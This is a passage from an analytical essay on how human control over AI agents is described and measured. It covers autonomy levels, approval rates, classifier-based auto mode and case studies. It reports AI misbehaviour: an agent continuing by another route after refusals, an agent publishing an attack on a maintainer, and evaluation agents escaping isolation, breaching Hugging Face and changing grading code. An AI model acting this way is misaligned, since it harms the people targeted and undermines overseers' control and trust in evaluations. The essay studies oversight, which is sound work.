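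The schemes also differ in which controllers they leave out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "principal" could be the programmer, the shop or both, and they allow that another AI system may sometimes have control. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the deploying company grants the permission and accepts the accountability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* names an operator who approves actions, a supervisor who can halt them and an "accountable owner" who sets the policy. None of the numbers reflects what the developer can do, such as cutting off the agent's access or changing the model behind it.

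The monitoring model is the easiest controller to overlook. If the shop changed it so that it could only write a log and not pause the agent, the shop would lose the only controller that could reliably act within seconds. The agent's level would stay the same under the definitions used by Feng and colleagues, Safin and Balta, and the OECD. It might change under those of Zheng and colleagues, if the monitor was the safeguard that justified A3.

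A monitor that can pause the agent may still add little if it has the same blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this with a ratio, ρ, which compares how often bad work gets past the checker with how often it would if the two systems failed independently:

ρ = P(bad work and missed) / [P(bad work) × P(missed)]

Suppose the agent makes a harmful edit on 2 per cent of nights, and the monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful edits that someone else planted as a test. If the agent's and monitor's failures were independent, a harmful edit would get through on 0.2 per cent of nights. But if the monitor misses half of the agent's own harmful edits, one gets through on 1 per cent of nights, and ρ, the ratio of the second rate to the first, is 5. The paper reports no new experiment, so the ratio is a proposal for now, but the shop would learn much more from it than from knowing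 that a second model is watching.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. A developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it operates at a given level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would state its maximum level for a particular model, set of tools and environment, in a form that other agents and developers could read. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the model, tools or environment changed.

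This has a clear advantage over the SAE levels, which manufacturers assign to their own products. It could also help engineers combine agents. If every agent in a group is at Level 1, they will all wait for instructions, while a group of only Level 5 agents may communicate so little that people struggle to steer it.

However, the proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", can place the same agent at different levels depending on the pass mark, even though its controls are identical. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate meets the pass mark, it is at Level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. An agent that completes 85 per cent of the tasks alone and 95 per cent with approvals is at Level 5 if the pass mark is 80 per cent and at Level 4 if it is 90 per cent.

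The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. Even if users can take over at any moment, an excellent agent might be rated Level 5 because it never needs the user, and a poor one with the same controls Level 2. This undercuts the essay's argument that autonomy is separate from capability. Testers could avoid the problem by checking the controls directly, for example by refusing approval and seeing whether the agent publishes anyway.

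A certificate also wouldn't prove that a person is involved, because the user can be an AI. The shop could replace the programmer with its scheduling agent and keep a Level 4 certificate, unless the issuer treated the user as part of the environment.

The levels also don't track risk very closely. Feng and colleagues point out that a Level 5 agent that can earn money alone is about as risky as a Level 4 agent that needs a single click of approval to do so. They also worry that users will approve actions without reading them, and they leave open how to prevent this.

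### Levels in rules and purchasing

The case for levels is mainly practical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without them, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden the harmless ones or leave the dangerous ones with too little oversight. Zheng and colleagues add that engineers, lawyers and risk managers all have to use a company's scheme, so it needs a small number of easy-to-understand levels. A company with hundreds of agents could reasonably approve the ones that only give advice after little or no review, and spend its time on those that act.

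Companies that adopt a scheme may also change it without meaning to. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's own agents by risk, uses Feng and colleagues' five levels and sets stricter controls for the higher ones. But it says the Level 5 user can only monitor the agent, and leaves out the off-switch. Safin and Balta's version of Level 5 lets the person intervene. A buyer promised a "Level 5 observer" role could therefore expect an off-switch, no switch, or the power to intervene.

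If the shop requires a director's signature for any agent above Level 3, the coding agent needs one under Feng and colleagues' scheme but might not under Zheng and colleagues', where a reviewer could put it at A3. The shop can solve this by naming the scheme in the rule.

Even when a label names its scheme, agents at the same level can have quite different controls. At Feng and colleagues' Level 4, the user may choose in advance which actions need approval. A second coding agent could stop only when it needs a password and otherwise publish any code without approval, and its seller could still plausibly call it Level 4. To keep untested code off its website, the shop would do better to require a named employee's approval before any agent publishes.

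## AI agents in use: how much control approval and monitoring give

An AI agent described as having "a human in the loop" may have someone who approves every command or someone who only typed the original request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives one of the few large counts of human involvement. Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through its programming interface, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The true share is probably lower, because when Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified a person where there was none. The figure also doesn't show whether the person could have stopped the call.

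### Run length and interruptions

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. It timed each turn from when the agent started work until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

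Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. If a 45-second turn contains ten actions, the user has an average of 4.5 seconds to read each one and object.

During the first study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

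The figures fit that account but don't establish it. The approval data came from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to give up approvals from the start. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per minute. If experienced users' turns lasted 81 seconds on average and newcomers' lasted 45, both groups would interrupt equally often per hour of work.

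*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent comparison, based on almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. The table shows its results for Claude Code only.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
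| Turns that the user interrupts | 5 to 9 per cent, rising with experience | 3.5 to 5.2 per cent |
| Turns in which the agent stops to ask for clarification | More than users interrupt | 3.0 to 3.2 per cent |

The last row matters because Anthropic treats the agent's own questions as an important kind of oversight. In the open-source sessions, the agent asked less often than people interrupted it. The developers in those sessions are early adopters who may not be typical, but the disagreement between the sources is a reason not to rely on an agent to ask for help.

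The open-source developers corrected the agent after about 46 per cent of prompts, far more often than they interrupted it. They made these corrections once the agent had finished its turn. That works well for code, because a developer can go back to an earlier version, but it is too late for an email that has already been sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls overnight would still take about eight irreversible actions.

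### Whether people check what they approve

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3 per cent of requests were bad, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A better test of whether users review requests carefully is to plant a bad one and see which users refuse it.

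Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Like the Uber operator in Tempe, the testers had to stay alert while almost nothing went wrong.

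The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approval requests with an automatic check. The exact rate may not hold in ordinary work, but even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still let most of them through.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved actions this way. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code. The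 developers reported their own habits, so the survey doesn't measure how many bad actions they approved.

People may do better with a few requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40 per cent of the time. They were selective, since 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 per cent allowed a public post about the trip. Some approvals weren't really mistakes, because a traveller might be glad of the call. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision and reported a high degree of control.

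Yan had another 35 participants write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and for 114 of their 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the assistant requested approval. When it did, they approved 67 per cent of the actions that went too far.

The wording of approval requests is part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in products on the market show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine but lets the agent run any code in the script. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those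 the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the request had not made the command's effects clear; some reports involved both. These reports can't be used to measure how often review works, because people rarely report cases where no file was harmed.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. This suggests that people still read a request when it describes something they can judge. The 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because many users who reject a plan probably just prefer another approach.

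Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". The interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest a different explanation, because people said they gave up reviewing when they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. Refusing a command also doesn't necessarily stop the agent from pursuing the same result. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route.

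### Software as the approver

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, software called a classifier checks each action in place of the user and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

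The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment (89.0 per cent). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

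In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He worries most about attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads, and would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

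Auto mode is probably safer for most users than approving requests themselves, but its approvals are not human control because software decides whether most actions go ahead. Anthropic sets most of the criteria, although users and administrators can add their own rules.

### What developers disclose

A buyer often can't find out how to watch or stop an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents. It found none for four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, even though they could run on their own. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. That does provide control, but an employee might hesitate to use it over one suspicious edit.

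Ten of the agents provided detailed records of their actions. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. Command-line coding agents requested approval before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents requested it only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started.

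The researchers rated the agents by user role, using the five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed. A single product could span most of the scale. HubSpot's agents were at Levels 1 to 3 while a customer was designing them and at Level 5 once an event, such as a change in a database, could trigger them.

These findings describe what developers had made public by the end of 2025. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. A product may have a stop button that isn't documented, but users who don't know where it is would get little benefit from it.

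### Article 14 and Singapore's framework

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. INNOQ's *Article 14* summarises this as being able to monitor, intervene in, understand and override the system. The article covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't apply to the online shop's coding agent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, which concerns regulated products.

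Singapore's government launched guidance specifically for AI agents in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as a best-practice guide. According to the trade publication FutureCIO, it advises organisations to define "significant checkpoints" where a person must give approval. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that organisations should allocate responsibilities among their teams and suppliers, audit regularly and monitor agents in real time.

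| Question | Article 14 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who can intervene? | People whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it | People to whom the organisation allocates responsibility |
| On which action? | Any output, or the whole system through a stop control | The checkpoints that the organisation defines |
| In what time? | While the system is in use, with no figure | In real time for monitoring, with no figure |

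The Act sets stricter requirements for who intervenes, because a separate article requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Singapore's checkpoints are better suited to agents, because setting them requires an organisation to decide which actions need human approval. Neither text specifies how many seconds or minutes a person must have to intervene. A stop button that nobody could reach in time would arguably fail the Act's requirement of effective oversight, but a regulator would have to decide what "effective" means for each system.

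The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as software matching a face in a crowd. Article 14(5), which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Time is less of a problem here because the action has to wait, but the check still depends on how attentive the two people are. If each missed 86 per cent of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and their misses were independent, about three-quarters of errors would get past both.

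Both the Act and Singapore's framework acknowledge automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much. Organisations could measure it by planting bad requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many their approvers refuse.

### Less control, or control in a different place

Fewer approvals could mean that people have less control, or that they now exercise it by planning, watching and interrupting. Anthropic prefers the second explanation and advises regulators not to require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in this advice, but some evidence supports it. Its June study found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and about 20 per cent of those about how to do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

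However, monitoring seems to do more to keep agents on task than to prevent the dangerous actions that approval gates are meant to stop. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent) or chosen a poor approach (54 per cent). Only 34 per cent intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards to compensate, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

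A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Someone who catches only about one dangerous command in seven, or one in twenty late in a long session, gives up little control by no longer approving each step. The loss is greater when nobody is watching either, because a user who has left for the night can neither approve commands nor interrupt the agent.

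Developers lose little by watching an agent instead of approving each action when they can easily undo its edits. Watching gives almost no control over a payment or deletion that takes less than a second, because the action is over before the person can react. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. They are more likely to read a request to approve such a change properly if the agent hasn't already asked them for approval many times that day.

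## Five AI cases in which the human part was disputed or misdescribed

Someone who uses a coding agent can at least see whether it asks for approval. Investors, journalists and strangers affected by an agent usually have only a description to go on. In the cases below, the description was wrong or disputed, or outsiders could not check it.

### Nate and Presto: remote workers behind "automation"

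Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that promised to let people "skip the checkout". A customer who found a pair of trainers on a shop's website would tap once, and AI would pick the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the purchase. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Saniger told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", except in "edge cases" where the AI failed.

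Prosecutors allege that the AI completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines made them by hand. The indictment also accuses Saniger of restricting access to the internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate, and of justifying this by calling the data a trade secret. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of deception, since Waymo also called its figures on remote help trade secrets while openly acknowledging that it had remote staff.

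Prosecutors say investors put more than $40 million into Nate, based in part on these claims. On 9 April 2025 they charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed a parallel civil action. Leiva (2025), a lawyer, describes the two cases as the Trump administration's first enforcement actions over "AI washing", or overstating a company's use of AI. The charges are allegations, and the law presumes Saniger innocent.

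The evidence against Presto Automation is firmer. Presto sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) contains the SEC's findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated "human order taking". In the first version that used Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. An off-site worker, often in the Philippines or India, then read the text and entered the order, for every order, and software read a confirmation aloud. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70 per cent of orders.

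Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Suppose that 100 customers place orders, a worker overseas enters all 100, and restaurant staff step in four times. The non-intervention rate is 96 per cent, although no order went through without a person. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that even by its own measure the average was only 85 per cent at restaurants using its technology. Four months earlier it had still been saying that Presto Voice took over 95 per cent of orders "without any human intervention", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*

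Investors put about $55.5 million into the deal that took Presto public in September 2022, and another $9.5 million into the company the following May. The SEC found that Presto made misleading statements while selling these shares. It also described an analyst covering the stock who took "non-intervention" in these statements to mean that no person anywhere was involved. The analyst learned only from a November 2023 filing how much of the work people did, and would have considered that information important when rating the stock.

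In October 2022 one Presto executive advised colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". Another objected in January 2023 that Presto was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine, after considering the company's financial condition.

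### The espionage campaign: a few human decisions in a "largely autonomous" attack

Nate and Presto allegedly passed off people's work as software's. In the next case, critics said a company had understated people's role in an attack.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group it identified as Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. However, the same document calls the attack "autonomous operations with human supervision", which is different from an attack in which nobody intervenes.

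People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials, and made the final decisions about which data to take. In its shorter public account, Anthropic put the human role at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Its full report gives times for two parts of the operation.

| Part of the operation | Claude's working time | Operator's time | What the operator approved |
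|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Exploiting the weakness |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Which data to take |

If the short times are paired with each other, and the long times likewise, the operator accounted for between 3 and 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic put people's share of the total effort at 10 to 20 per cent. People made all of the decisions to escalate that Anthropic lists. These figures don't conflict, because the first measures time, the second effort and the third decisions. On the 1978 scale, Claude was at about level 5 when it had to wait for approval and at level 7 or above for hours in between.

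None of the percentages appears to include the work of building the software that coordinated the attack. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. He described the campaign as the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but it still needed a human operator.

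Klein also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. This was part of Anthropic's evidence that the attackers were Chinese state employees. It is also weak evidence that the campaign depended on people being at work, since fully autonomous software could have kept running all weekend.

Outside experts disagreed about the label. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, described "a hybrid model" in which AI coordinated the work under human direction. Mitrokotsa found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept, partly because Claude had invented credentials that people then had to check. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but that the AI had largely coordinated them.

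Claude's mistakes suggest that the operators had more checking to do than the headline figure implies. But they don't show who was in control, since a machine can act independently and still be wrong. The stronger objection came from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had needed to intervene. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the attack that others could check. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with firms and research labs, but the public still has only Anthropic's estimate of the human share.

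Others soon repeated the estimate. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) noted that experts had expected fully autonomous attacks in 12 to 18 months, and concluded from Anthropic's figure that the "timeline just shrank". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* described agents "autonomously executing up to 90% of the attack" and called democratic nations dangerously unprepared. Anthropic's full report had applied the figure to "tactical" work, which excludes choosing targets and approving each escalation. The press and policy writers are only partly to blame for dropping that qualification, because Anthropic's own public summary says that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent "of the campaign".

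For an organisation under attack, the difference may not matter much. An approval that takes ten minutes barely slows a four-hour intrusion, and at that rate one operator could in theory supervise about two dozen intrusions at once. People controlled whether each attack went ahead, but requiring their approval limited the number of attacks far less than doing the work by hand would have.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and improved its detection of such attacks. The terms used to describe such attacks did not become much clearer afterwards. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a later operation as an "autonomous hacking campaign". UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that the attackers tried more than 460 targets, that the AI broke into none of them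 autonomously, and that people compromised all three confirmed victims by hand. "Autonomous" was accurate for finding targets and starting attacks, but not for any attack that succeeded. Unit 42 warned that the AI had failed only narrowly.

### The Matplotlib agent: an attack with an unknown author

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor improvement to the code of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because contributions had to come from people. The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of "gatekeeping".

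MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, a free program for operating such agents. Shambaugh wrote that it had acted autonomously, and Simon Willison (2026) judged it "autonomous enough" to have responded to the rejection with the post. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* more cautiously called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted that a lot of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from people pretending to be AI.

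Shambaugh looked for evidence in the account's public activity and published the results in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on the personal blog The Shamblog. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. No single person could plausibly have typed everything, but telling an agent to write an attack takes less than a minute, so it's impossible to tell from the record whether somebody did. In an interview with Weiss, published in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

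According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator had set the agent up as an "autonomous scientific coder" to find and fix faults in scientific software. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional".

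One line of the statement is unclear. As published, it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, which would reverse the meaning.

If the rest is true, the operator could have intervened throughout but had told the agent not to ask. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The agent's standing instructions make it even harder to tell who decided what. They included "Don't stand down" and a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", but also a rule not to "be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the combative lines had appeared. A person may therefore have written all the instructions that led to the attack, or the agent may have written some of them.

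In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated how likely each explanation was.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's estimate | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | Posts too long and too fast for a person; a writing style unlike the operator's |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | No private logs; the operator could send messages throughout |
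| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; human impostors on Moltbook |

These numbers are Shambaugh's own estimates, and he was the person the post attacked, though he sets out the evidence on each side fairly. The first two explanations can be almost impossible to tell apart from outside, because an operator who read a draft and silently let it through would have left the same public record as one who was asleep.

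Readers mostly relied on the post itself. In an earlier entry on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. Its complaint seems to have persuaded them, which has little to do with how autonomous they thought the agent was. Shambaugh took personal reassurance from the description. He told Weiss that he had never been afraid, because he knew that no angry, unhinged person was behind the post. If the operator did order the post, that reassurance was misplaced.

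Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account soon became inactive. He argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public, since either people have an easy tool for harassment or software may attack whoever gets in its way. That seems right about the danger, but autonomy still seems to matter for blame, because someone who ordered the attack would have meant to harm him, while someone who ignored the agent would have been careless. Nobody has publicly identified the operator, and Shambaugh told Weiss that finding them would probably mean going to court to get records from GitHub, which hosts the code, and then from an email provider.

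### The OpenAI evaluation: "isolated" agents that acted together

The Matplotlib agent's operator had chosen to leave it alone, but in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had much more independence than it had intended.

METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the AI agents in a cybersecurity skills evaluation had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, although each agent was supposedly isolated. About 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

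The agents chose an outside target and worked on it together, although OpenAI had set the task and the boundaries, so its staff appeared to control what the agents could affect. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They retrieved private grading code and changed evaluation settings. An evaluator controls a test partly through those settings, so the agents had taken over that part of the control.

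OpenAI was relying on the isolation, and so in effect was Hugging Face, which was not running the test. The usual autonomy levels would not have warned either company. Most schemes rate one agent at a time, and a rating of what an agent can reach is accurate only if its barriers work. Under Safin and Balta's scheme, for example, a reviewer who trusted the isolation would have given the agents a low rating for agency, since they could supposedly change nothing outside the test. That rating would have matched the design but understated the agents' actual reach. SAE levels have the same limitation, because they also describe what the designers intended.

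OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the company was monitoring every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The allegation concerns the safeguards, not the word "isolated". If the state wins, OpenAI will be responsible for an attack that its agents chose, much as a British developer is responsible for a car's traffic infractions.

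### Whether the wording did the harm

| Case | What people confused | Evidence that the wording did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nate | Remote human work with automation | Weak: prosecutors allege deliberate deceit |
| Presto | Remote human work with automation | Fairly strong: an analyst misread a specific term |
| Espionage campaign | Supervision with independence | Weak: others repeated the claim, with no known loss |
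| Matplotlib agent | Possible human direction with independence | Very weak: the post itself did the harm |
| OpenAI evaluation | Intended isolation with actual isolation | Very weak: the barriers failed |

A rough test is to ask what would have changed if the same people had described the system accurately. Anthropic published its report after the spies had broken into their targets, so the report's wording can't have contributed to the intrusions. The wording could have led governments or companies to prepare for the wrong kind of attack, but there is no evidence that any did. The blog post about Shambaugh would have been just as unpleasant with "written on my operator's orders" at the top, but readers would have known whom to blame.

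The test works less well for the OpenAI evaluation. An accurate description would have shown that the agents weren't isolated, and OpenAI would presumably have stopped the evaluation. But even with a clearer vocabulary, OpenAI could not have written that description until it found out that the barriers had failed.

Better terms would not have helped Nate's investors either, if the prosecutors are right that Saniger knew the claim was false. The phrase "without human intervention" is already clear. Someone willing to lie about an automation rate can also lie about who approves each purchase, though a more specific lie may be easier for an investor to check.

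Presto is the only one of these companies for which there is good evidence that an ambiguous term misled a particular person, in this case an analyst. The term "non-intervention" was accurate if it meant that restaurant staff did not intervene, but the analyst took it to mean that nobody did, which was false. Presto's claim to have eliminated human order taking was false rather than ambiguous. The evidence has limits, since the analyst is anonymous and the findings come from a settlement that no court tested.

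It is also hard to tell whether Presto chose its wording in bad faith. The SEC needed to show only negligence for the main violation, so the order doesn't establish that Presto set out to deceive anyone. But several executives had warned that the company's terms could mislead people, and Presto kept using those terms with investors.

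## What a description of an AI agent's control must contain

The analyst who misread Presto's "non-intervention" rate is one of the few people demonstrably misled by an autonomy term. In most other cases, the evidence is weaker or something other than the label caused the trouble.

| Case | Label or claim | Where control sat | Who was wrong, and about what | Evidence against the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
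| Ordinary crewed ships | "Degree One" | Officers aboard | Perhaps some owners, about what to put on forms | Ambiguous: an insurer's general report, with no named case |
| HMNZS *Manawanui* | None | The autopilot | The crew, about the steering mode | None |
| Telephone survey of drivers | "Autopilot" | The driver | Many respondents, about taking their hands off the wheel | Shown, for first impressions |
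| Tesla crash, Key Largo | "Autopilot" | The driver, with software steering | The driver, about what the car would do | Alleged: testimony shows the mistake, not that the name caused it |
| Uber crash, Tempe | Presumably Level 4 | Software, with a test operator to supervise | Nobody known | None |
| Waymo and the school bus | Level 4 | Software, acting on a remote worker's answer | Nobody known | Ambiguous |
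| Wayve and Uber, London | "Autonomous" ride-hailing | Software, with a licensed driver to supervise | Nobody known | Ambiguous |
| Patriot and Tornado | "Autonomous" battery | Software identified the target; the crew fired | The crew, about the aircraft | None |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | "Fully autonomous weapons" | Depends on the weapon | Nobody known | Ambiguous |
| Nate | "Without human intervention" | Contractors in a call centre | Investors, about who made the purchases | Alleged |
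| Presto | "Non-intervention" | Off-site workers | A stock analyst, about who took the orders | Shown, in a regulator's settled findings |
| Espionage campaign | "Largely executed without human intervention" | Claude for most steps, operators for each escalation | Possibly readers of the news | Ambiguous |
| Matplotlib agent | "Autonomous" | The agent, its operator or both | Unknown | Ambiguous |
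| OpenAI evaluation | "Isolated" agents | The agents, beyond the limits OpenAI had set | OpenAI, about its barriers | None: the barriers failed |

Even when a label misled nobody, it usually left out the information outsiders most needed. For example, an outsider couldn't learn from "Level 4" that a worker in Michigan could tell the car that a school bus had no active signals.

### How agents differ from ships and cars

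All the people and programs that share control of a ship or a car act on the same machine, and it can usually stop somewhere fairly safely.

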